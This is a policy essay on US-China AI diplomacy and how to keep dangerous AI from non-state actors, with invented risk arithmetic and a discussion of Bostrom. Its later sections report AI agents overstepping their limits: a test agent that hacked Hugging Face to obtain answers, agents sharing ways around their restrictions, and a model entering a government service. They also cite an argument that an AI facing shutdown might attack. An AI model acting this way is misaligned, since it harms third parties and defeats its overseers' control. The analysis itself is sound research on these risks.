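On 14 May 2026, during Trump's visit to Beijing, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the United States and China would set up a protocol of best practices to keep non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful AI models, according to a Reuters report carried by TechCentral, a South African news site. That aim is close to the purpose of Resolution 1540, applied to AI.

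The announcement came when it did because of Anthropic's Mythos model, which had exposed serious flaws in widely used software. American officials feared that criminals or terrorists would use the model to disrupt markets, and the Treasury was helping the country's eleven largest banks repair their systems. That is probably also why a finance minister made the announcement. Chinese banks face the same danger, so both governments had a self-interested reason to act.

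Bessent also said he did not think there would be any discussions with China on AI if China were leading. He thought Beijing was interested in guardrails because the United States was ahead. He said the United States would give AI models "US best practices, US values" and then roll them out to the world.

If Bessent is right, the talks could end when China catches up, and the best Chinese open-weight models are only months behind. But his remark explains only part of China's interest. A Chinese government that fears an engineered pathogen or an attack on its banks has reason to keep dangerous models from private groups whether or not it leads in AI. Being behind has more bearing on who writes the rules. Bessent had called it "of utmost importance" that the United States keep its lead, which gave Chinese officials grounds to suspect that the protocol was a way to preserve it.

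Public knowledge of the protocol comes from Bessent's announcement. Nearly seven months later, neither government appears to have published any part of a protocol. Resolution 1540 was adopted seven months after President Bush proposed it. Its early drafts were not public either, so officials may have a draft of the protocol that they haven't published.

### The Washington summit

AI next came up in trade talks on 20 September, when Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. Bessent said the discussions had focused on trade and AI, according to The Korea Times' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). The Chinese account in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions AI in one closing sentence. Four days later, China's commerce ministry described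 the meeting as the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

That description matters because the trade consultations depend on a tariff truce, which the two leaders extended that week by only two months. In 2024, American security officials and Chinese diplomats handled the AI talks. The officials who negotiate tariffs now also handle AI, so a quarrel over soybeans or rare earths could more easily delay talks about pathogens. But trade officials met often in 2026, while the Geneva delegations never met again.

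Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September. American officials had announced plans for an incident line before the leaders met, but the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, according to Kelly, Mishra and Murphy's *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (2026). Both governments issued statements the next day. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) both report that the two countries would create a channel for communicating about AI-related incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November.

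The two governments described the dialogue differently. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Xinhua referred to the "next round", which implies that the New York talks had been the first. The White House also said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China's Foreign Ministry continued to use "artificial intelligence".

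The disagreement over wording could affect which systems the two countries discuss. A dialogue about superintelligence might cover only the most advanced systems, which companies keep on their own servers. Small actors are more likely to use older models that they have downloaded, which a dialogue about AI in general could also cover.

Trump said at the time he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. China's Foreign Ministry said on 28 September that it would keep talking with the United States through the dialogue, but also stressed the UN's central role in governing AI, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). Since the United States rejects global governance of AI, the two countries would still have to settle whether to take any rule on non-state actors to the UN.

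### Whether the November round took place

Both sides described an agenda for November. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also warned that the two governments' interests "will not always coincide".

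玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, gave a Chinese version in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. It cited people involved in the negotiations, who said that time had been very short in September, so the two countries planned to take up specific problems in November. The account suggested that they first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what to do if one side failed to report. It also called for more countries to have a say. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told the account that California could move first and build trust while the federal government moved slowly.

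It is unclear whether the round took place. On 17 November the governments had still not announced a date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders, and Bessent had said beforehand that their meeting would advance the dialogue. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri's opinion article in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the next dialogue as scheduled for November. The leaders' meeting may have replaced the round, or officials may have met without announcing it. No separate round appears to have been reported by early December, and neither government had published answers to the questions on the Chinese agenda.

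The two governments also gave different accounts of what Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen about AI. Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and he called this one of the trip's major achievements, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But he described the agreement once as covering "any military decisions" and once as covering only major operations. The difference matters a lot for an army that lets software choose the targets of small drones, because the narrower version might not cover those decisions.

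China's account is less specific. Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI's security risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", as Xiong (2026) reports in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*. Trump called for cooperation on superintelligence. China's account mentions no agreement on military decisions and describes no safety mechanism, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) points out. Trump also told the summit that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI.

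| Meeting | What came out of it on AI | Who announced it |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | An exchange of views | Both, in separate accounts |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Both |
| Busan, October 2025 | AI named as a promising field for cooperation | China |
| Beijing, May 2026 | A planned protocol to keep the strongest models from non-state actors | United States |
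| Washington, September 2026 | An incident channel, and a dialogue to meet in November | Both |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans involved in military decisions that use AI | United States |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | A call to keep AI under human control | China |

Only two of the items both governments announced commit them to anything, and neither requires them to restrain private groups. The only item about non-state actors came from the American side. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at a summit in Miami in mid-December.

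### What the talks lack beside Resolution 1540

Resolution 1540 obliges each state to pass and enforce laws that bar non-state actors from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. No joint announcement by the United States and China obliges either country to pass a law, prosecute anyone or make a company refuse a customer. Bessent's protocol might have come closer to creating such obligations, but the "best practices" it refers to are usually only advice.

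The two governments also have no list of what they would control. The resolution's term "related materials" is loose, but it refers to treaties and export lists that customs officers already use. The United States and China have not named a model, a level of ability or a kind of assistance that both consider too dangerous for non-state actors. They have yet to agree on what a major risk is, as acknowledged in the Chinese agenda for November.

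Finally, there is no body to receive reports. The 1540 Committee is weak, but it has experts, a standard form and a record of which states have reported to it. The incident channel is the nearest equivalent, but EconoTimes found no public information on who would staff it, which incidents would qualify or what either side should do after an alert.

The United States and China could disagree about which incidents belong in the channel. OpenAI disclosed that in June 2026 one of its models, during internal training and testing, got into non-public parts of an Australian government service for health insurance statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached any patient's records. The American government might treat this as a private matter between a company and Australia, while China might think the channel is meant for cases like this, where a model breaks out of a test. Agreeing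 on a threshold in advance would settle whether to use the channel in such cases.

In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Christopher LaRoche cited the Cold War crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow as a precedent. He warned that even with a channel, one government could mistake a technical failure for an attack if the two sides lacked shared criteria for giving notice and a common idea of how to respond.

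But the channel would do much less about non-state actors. Bessent described it as a way for each government to notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models. If a gang in a third country downloads a Chinese open-weight model and uses it to shut down a port in California, the Chinese government may learn of the attack only from the news, too late for its warning to be of use to the Americans. A warning would be more useful after an accident at a company, because the company and its government can know about it before anyone abroad does.

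Reporting an accident also exposes a weakness to a rival, so a government may wait until it understands the problem or until someone else has noticed it. The Chinese suggestion to agree in advance on how to deal with a failure to report addresses this, although it is hard to see what penalty either side would accept.

### Fentanyl and telecom fraud

The two governments have also tried to act against private groups in fields other than AI. In the statements of September 2026, the White House welcomed China's decision to put export controls on two more chemicals used to make the opioid fentanyl, and both governments noted recent arrests. In Shenzhen, Xi said cooperation against narcotics and telecom fraud had brought positive results. Unlike the AI talks, the fentanyl cooperation includes named goods, national controls on them and prosecutions.

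China's cooperation on fentanyl has also depended on its relationship with the United States. Fentanyl kills far more people in the United States than in China, so China gains little at home from policing the trade. China suspended talks on narcotics in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and resumed them after Biden and Xi met in November 2023. At Busan, the United States halved a tariff it had imposed over fentanyl, and China agreed to do more to control the chemicals used to make the drug.

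China has its own reason to act against scam centers in Southeast Asia, which have robbed many Chinese citizens. In 2023, without needing an American concession, it put strong pressure on the militias that protected such centers in northern Myanmar, and those militias handed over thousands of suspects.

If AI follows the same pattern, China would act on its own against models that threaten people in China, but would want something in return for stopping tools that criminals use mainly on Americans. China might also stop cooperating on those tools during the next crisis over Taiwan. Fentanyl is also an easier case than AI because an official can test a drum of chemicals and compare the result with a list.

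### How observers judge the talks

The National Institute for Public Policy, an American defense research institute, published a paper in July 2026 predicting that China would cheat on an AI agreement. This is a strong objection to any deal that limits the two powers' own AI, because a government could gain a great deal by secretly continuing to train a better model. The objection is weaker against a joint rule on non-state actors, because China would gain nothing by secretly letting a sect learn to make a pathogen.

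A government might gain something by ignoring hackers who attack only foreign targets, as Russia has done with ransomware gangs, and this cheating would be hard to prove. The objection is therefore strongest when the damage is abroad.

Scholars at Tsinghua University in Beijing blame Washington, arguing that its policies contradict its stated aims. Plenty of evidence from the autumn of 2026 supports them. The Commerce Department tightened its chip rules three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. Earlier that month, on a video call with Bessent and Greer, the Chinese side had expressed "serious concern" over recent restrictions, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026). Bessent had announced in May that the two countries would work together to keep strong models from non-state actors, but in November he said that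 an American lead was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

A government can consistently deny chips to a rival while working with it against terrorists, as the superpowers did when they raced to build missiles but still kept nuclear weapons from others. But the critics have a point about the effect on negotiations. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new chip curbs and the unfinished tariff deal to test the two countries' improved relations. China's conduct is similarly contradictory, since Xi calls for AI to stay controllable while encouraging open source.

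Other observers propose more modest steps that need little trust. Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander, who write on technology policy, want a limited technical exchange between the two countries. Kyle Chan told EconoTimes that cooperation could begin with technical information that isn't sensitive, though he warned that distrust could hinder even this. Bessent's plan to compare testing practices is a step of this kind, so it may be the most likely result of the dialogue. Comparing tests would help the two governments agree on which models are dangerous, but a model they both found dangerous would remain available until one of them restricted it.

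Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, proposes that the United States and China act in parallel, each regulating its own companies for its own reasons without waiting for a treaty. This would avoid most of the problem of cheating, because neither government would be giving anything up in exchange for the other's promise.

The weakness of parallel action is that neither government acts in return for action by the other. Each still has reason to police groups that could harm its own people, but little reason to police gangs that attack only foreigners. Parallel action could therefore be enough for engineered pathogens. For hacking tools, it would probably leave gaps when the victims live in the other country, unless each government expected the other to respond in kind.

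Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, is more hopeful. He told the Associated Press that the attention to working-level contacts and crisis management in September suggested an effort to make the relationship more durable. The dialogue provides little evidence of this so far, because it may not have met even once since the leaders created it.

Abiri, in Caixin, considers the incident channel a good first step but points out that it operates only after something has gone wrong. He wants the two governments to discuss next what a developer must do before releasing a powerful system, and he sees American policy as the obstacle. Pre-release requirements are the more useful subject for keeping AI from non-state actors, because an alert can't retrieve copies of a model's weights after they are published. A requirement to test the model first takes effect while the company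 can still decide not to publish.

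## What threats would remain for the defender

Even if the United States and China agreed on far more than an incident channel, and every state then kept dangerous AI from nearly all private groups, police work would mostly remove the weakest attackers. A defender would still face rival states, groups working for a government, thieves who already had a copy of a model, and AI agents that nobody had told to attack. These threats weaken the three-step argument's conclusion that the defender could then safely keep its own AI restricted.

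### A thousand groups and two rivals

The numbers in this example are invented. Expected harm is calculated separately for small groups and for peer rivals, and then added up:

expected harm per year = attackers × chance that each attacks × chance of success × harm per success

Suppose a thousand private groups have AI good enough for a serious attack. If each has a 1 percent chance of attacking in a given year, and each attack has a 10 percent chance of success, the defender can expect an average of one successful attack a year. Suppose there are also two peer rivals, states whose AI and resources roughly match the defender's. If each has a 2 percent chance of attacking in a given year and succeeds half the time, they add 0.02 successful attacks a year, for a total of 1.02.

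If joint policing keeps the AI from 95 percent of the groups, 50 are left. They carry out 0.05 successful attacks a year, and the total number of successful attacks falls by 93 percent, to 0.07 a year.

The result looks much worse once the size of the attacks is included. Suppose a successful attack by a group does one unit of harm and one by a rival state does 100, because a state can attack many targets at once and follow up with its armed forces. Expected harm then starts at 3.0 units a year, 2.0 of them from rivals. The policing does not affect those 2.0 units, so the total falls only to 2.05, a reduction of about a third.

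The benefit of policing depends heavily on the assumptions. Each row below changes one of them.

| Change | Harm before policing | Harm after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.00 | 2.05 | 32% |
| A rival's success does 10 units of harm | 1.20 | 0.25 | 79% |
| Each rival has a 0.2% chance of attacking | 1.20 | 0.25 | 79% |
| Each group has a 0.1% chance of attacking | 2.10 | 2.01 | 5% |
| The 50 remaining groups succeed 40% of the time | 3.00 | 2.20 | 27% |
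| A group's success does 100 units of harm | 102 | 7 | 93% |

*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* argues that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. If so, a chance of 0.1 percent or less may be more realistic for the worst attacks, and policing would do little to reduce the total, most of which would come from the rivals. The row with a 40 percent success rate is included because the groups that get past policing will probably be more capable than average. A cloud company is more likely to turn away a careless amateur than a patient group with money and a front company.

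The three-step argument is strongest for biological weapons, in the last row. An engineered pathogen spreads by itself, so a small group's release could do as much damage as a state's. Policing is therefore most valuable against these weapons, and rival governments also have the most reason to cooperate against them.

In the same example, the arrangement would lose its whole benefit if disputes over it raised each rival's yearly chance of attacking from 2 percent to 2.95 percent, and any larger rise would make it harmful overall. If working together instead lowered that chance to 1 percent, harm would fall by another unit, slightly more than the reduction from policing. These figures are not based on evidence, but a small change in relations between major powers could plausibly matter more than a large change in the number of capable groups.

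### Bostrom on policing and global governance

The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a similar distinction between small groups and rival states in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless governments become much better at control. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world economic output for over a decade. Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true.

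He calls the present state of the world the "semi-anarchic default condition". It has three features:

- States can't reliably stop every individual or small group on their territory from doing something that nearly everyone condemns.
- No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have many different motives, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

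One kind of vulnerability arises when mass destruction becomes easy. Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. The threat of punishment would not deter everyone, because some people would accept certain capture or death. Governments would need preventive policing that stopped almost every attempt.

Another kind of threat arises when powerful states have strong incentives to use a weapon. Bostrom's example is a world in which any nuclear power that struck first would survive almost unharmed. Perfect policing at home would not help, because the government is the danger. Such policing might make matters worse, since the bloodiest wars have depended on states that were very good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their own people. Bostrom thinks this threat requires global governance, meaning an authority able to make states keep the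 peace and accept inspection.

Some dangers require both controls within each state and a way to make every state adopt them. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, Bostrom says it would be unacceptable for even a single state to lack the necessary controls. That would include a well-run democracy that refused them on privacy grounds as well as a country without a working police force. Resolution 1540 is a weak version of this combination because the Council has no reliable way to make states carry it out.

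Bostrom also gives a reason to doubt that removing most of the dangerous people would remove most of the danger. He estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk from easy mass destruction by only 5 or 10 percent. Nobody knows how destructive a new technology will be, so devastation might take one such person, a thousand, or a million. If the number needed is equally likely to fall within each power of ten, across a range of three to six powers, then halving the number of people covers only 0.3 of one power, which is 10 percent of the shorter range and 5 percent of the longer.

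Applying the same arithmetic to a 95 percent cut gives a reduction of between 22 and 43 percent, far less than the 95 percent fall in successful group attacks in the invented example. The figures differ because the example counts every attack that policing prevents, while Bostrom asks whether enough attackers remain to devastate civilization. Counting prevented attacks is the better guide for ordinary crime, but Bostrom's measure is better for a weapon that might need only one user, and by that measure denial looks much less effective.

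Bostrom's remedy would be very intrusive. In its most extreme form, everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, software watches for suspicious activity, and officers review what it flags. Bostrom calculates that this would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1 percent of world economic output. He acknowledges that such a system could protect despotic governments from rebellion, and that a captured world government might be impossible to remove, but he does not try to weigh these dangers against the benefits.

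As long as a dangerous AI capability depends on inputs that a few companies hold, governments can regulate those companies instead of watching everybody. Once a model with that capability can run on a home computer, preventing every misuse would require something closer to the surveillance Bostrom describes.

### Attackers who escape the policing

Even good policing would miss four kinds of attacker. They differ in whether a government directs them, how capable their AI is and whether anyone could arrest them.

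In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it suspected of links to the Chinese state had used its Claude model to automate an espionage campaign against about 30 organizations. Resolution 1540's definition of a non-state actor would exclude such a group if it had official authority for its work. The definition would cover a criminal gang that a government merely tolerates, but that government is responsible for policing the gang and may benefit when the gang harms a rival.

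In *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances* (2026), Imran Khalid notes that the group in the espionage case used an American model through a commercial service, and that the company caught it where no export rule had. He concludes that rules on what AI companies must detect, log and report would do more than screening customers by nationality. This is right for hosted models, but if the group had downloaded an open-weight model, the developer would have had nothing to detect. Qi Haotian argues in a reply to Chan that companies, researchers and individual developers often work between state regulation and private use, so separate rules for states and private groups will fit many of them badly.

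Stolen weights would give a small group a frontier model without waiting years for costs to fall. A thief copies the weights and leaves the original in place, so the company may not notice, and public records are a poor guide to how often this happens. The nearest well-documented case involved secrets other than weights. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing confidential information about the company's AI computing systems for the benefit of China. He had worked inside the company, where border controls and customer checks do not apply. RAND warned in 2024 that if AI improved rapidly over the next few years, companies would need to start investing immediately in the security of their weights.

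North Korea is much too weak to be a peer rival of the United States or China, but its hackers work for the government, so a ban on non-state actors would not cover them. They also steal money as a criminal gang would, and in February 2025 they took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, according to the FBI. Sanctions deter a government less when it is already under heavy sanctions. Other countries can deny North Korea chips and accounts with AI companies, but its hackers can download the same open-weight models as everyone else.

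AI agents that act without instruction are even harder to fit into a system for policing people. In July 2026, for example, an agent breached Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on a set of hacking problems. OpenAI had loosened the models' safeguards to measure their full ability, and the agent broke in to get the answers (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*).

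Experts disagreed about whether to call the agent "rogue". Alan Woodward of the University of Surrey told Stokel-Walker that it had cheated to complete a task it was given. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organization Apollo Research, thought the word fitted because hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to finish the task. He did not mean that the model had developed malicious goals of its own, though the distinction made little difference to the victim.

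Khalid describes an earlier episode in which OpenAI's agents posted about 18,000 messages on a disused German wiki, sharing ways around their restrictions.

Keeping AI from outsiders would not have prevented either episode, because the agents belonged to a company that any licensing system would have approved. Better containment might have prevented them. Stephen Casper of Harvard told Stokel-Walker that the test did not seem well isolated or well monitored. Joshua Saxe, a security specialist, said OpenAI should probably have kept the test physically separate from outside networks.

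The first agents to misbehave may be weak. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* argues that an AI expecting its developer to shut it down or replace it might act despite a poor chance of success, and that an AI might also overestimate its abilities. Defenders could then face failed attempts before successful ones. They can't count on this, though, because the agent that reached Hugging Face was using some of the best models in existence.

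### What a restricted defender can handle

A major state or large company has three advantages over a small group. It gets new models before they become freely available, it can run more copies of them, and it has legitimate access to the systems it protects. The breach at Hugging Face shows how valuable that access is, although the attacker was not a small group.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company's own AI-assisted monitoring first detected the intrusion. The company then used AI agents to work out from its logs what the attacker had done, which credentials it had touched and which activity was a decoy. This took hours instead of the usual days. No outsider could have done this, because only Hugging Face had the full logs.

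When Hugging Face investigated the incident, it first tried leading commercial models. The providers' safeguards blocked its requests because they contained real attack commands, and the safeguards could not tell an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on its own machines instead. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, points out that a US ban on Chinese models would have removed this option. A rule against open-weight models would have removed it too, unless the rule made an exception for defenders.

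Hugging Face does not consider this an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advises defenders to choose and check, before an incident, a capable model that they can run themselves. AI companies could also verify defenders in advance and give them versions of their models that will analyze malicious code. Either remedy would remove a restriction that protected nobody in this case and keep more useful ones, such as requiring a person's approval before an agent shuts down a hospital ward.

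The case also shows the limits of a defender's advantages. The attacker spread through several internal clusters over a weekend and obtained credentials before Hugging Face removed it. The company then changed its alerts so that a serious warning would reach a person within minutes on any day. Hugging Face had no head start either, because one of the attacking models was more capable than anything OpenAI had released. A defender can expect to have newer AI than a group using downloaded models, but not when the attacker comes from a frontier laboratory's own tests or has stolen that laboratory's weights.

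Greater computing power helps most when the defender can use it before an attack. A software company can run thousands of AI agents on its own code and fix the flaws they find before attackers get an equivalent model. Computing power helps much less with the slower work of replacing old equipment or vaccinating people.

Byrnes is less hopeful in an essay on out-of-control AGIs, partly because people would not trust even well-behaved systems with enough freedom to act. Joint policing would reduce that problem somewhat. If foreign police reliably seized servers used in attacks, a bank's AI would have less need for permission to break into them. But a request to foreign police can take days, by which time an AI-driven attack may be over, since it may last only hours.

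Byrnes is also writing about defending the whole world. A bank needs to protect only its own network, which it knows well and can disconnect. Stopping an AGI that copies itself between computers, or a pathogen that spreads between people, requires action in places where the defender has no access and perhaps no legal authority. The restrictions would handicap the defender much more in those places.

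A restricted defender can therefore probably handle the remaining small groups if the attackers are using older models, the defender has had time to act on what its newer models found, and the damage from an occasional successful attack is recoverable. The damage from most theft and extortion is. A hospital with good backups can restore its records and lose only a day's work, though an attack that interrupts treatment can still kill patients.

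Some attacks would be unacceptable even if they succeeded only once. In the invented example, there is about a 5 percent chance that at least one of the 50 remaining groups succeeds in a given year. If nothing changes and their attempts are independent, that chance rises to 63 percent over twenty years, the same as for the original thousand groups in a single year. If only one group remained, it would have a 2 percent chance of succeeding over those twenty years.

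Bostrom compares two cases in which five people with some skill can make a weapon in a year. If the weapon is a crude nuclear device of a few kilotons, he thinks most cities would probably escape destruction. If it is a biological agent that can kill billions from a single release, he expects civilization to be destroyed within a few years. Denial would buy time in the second case, but to prevent that outcome it would have to be nearly perfect and last indefinitely. Defenders would also need to make attacks less likely to succeed or less deadly, for instance by detecting outbreaks early and stockpiling protective equipment.

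### Why rival states need a separate answer

Against a peer rival, the defender loses two of its three advantages, because the rival has models about as good and enough chips to run them. The rival also may not accept the same restrictions. The defender still knows its own systems best, but it would be under strong pressure to loosen its safety limits. If it did, policing small groups would not provide the safety expected from the three-step argument. A military version without limits could also escape during a test or be stolen, adding to the attackers that policing misses.

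A government might try to use restricted AI against criminals and keep an unrestricted system for war. It would have to know who was attacking to choose between them, and a state can use a criminal gang or disguise its own operation as a criminal one. The defender may not know whether it is facing a state or criminals during the first hours of a serious attack, when the choice matters most.

Denying access to dangerous AI can't stop a country that trains its own frontier models, so the defender would have to rely mainly on deterrence. Bostrom notes that making even a few powerful states more peaceful could help a great deal, and that this is easier than changing the minds of nearly everyone who wants mass destruction.

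Deterrence still depends on being able to retaliate. Bostrom recounts that American plans in the early Cold War leaned more toward striking Soviet nuclear forces first in a crisis. By the mid-1960s both superpowers had forces that could survive a first strike, above all missiles on submarines, so neither could escape retaliation by attacking first. It is unclear what would preserve the ability to retaliate, as submarines did, if AI let one state disable another's networks and weapons before it could respond.

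The post *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* is much more pessimistic. It supposes that many people or governments control AGI that can rapidly improve itself. Each could hide its system, let it grow stronger and attack first, and the first attacker would probably win. The post compares this to a prisoner's dilemma played only once, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer peace. Repeated dealings normally make cooperation easier because each side can punish betrayal later, but a side that loses everything in the first attack cannot retaliate.

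This conclusion depends on an AI improving quickly without anyone noticing, but the standoff that Hendrycks and colleagues describe works only if rivals discover a dangerous project in time to sabotage it. Deterrence therefore depends more on whether rivals can see each other's projects than on how well they police their own citizens.

An agreement between governments could cover conduct that policing does not. Khalid wants the United States and China to agree on which civilian infrastructure neither may attack, and on what each should do when an autonomous system takes an action neither government ordered. He considers it unrealistic to ask China to give up offensive AI while the United States develops its own. He cites a TechCrunch report from June 2026 that the National Security Agency was preparing Anthropic's Mythos model for offensive cyber operations.

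Such an agreement would need different checks from those in Resolution 1540. A government can show that it polices private groups by reporting its laws and prosecutions. To show that it is restraining its own military AI, it would have to reveal something about programs it keeps secret from the rival it is negotiating with. The five permanent members did not have to do this in 2004 because they had left their own arsenals out of the resolution.
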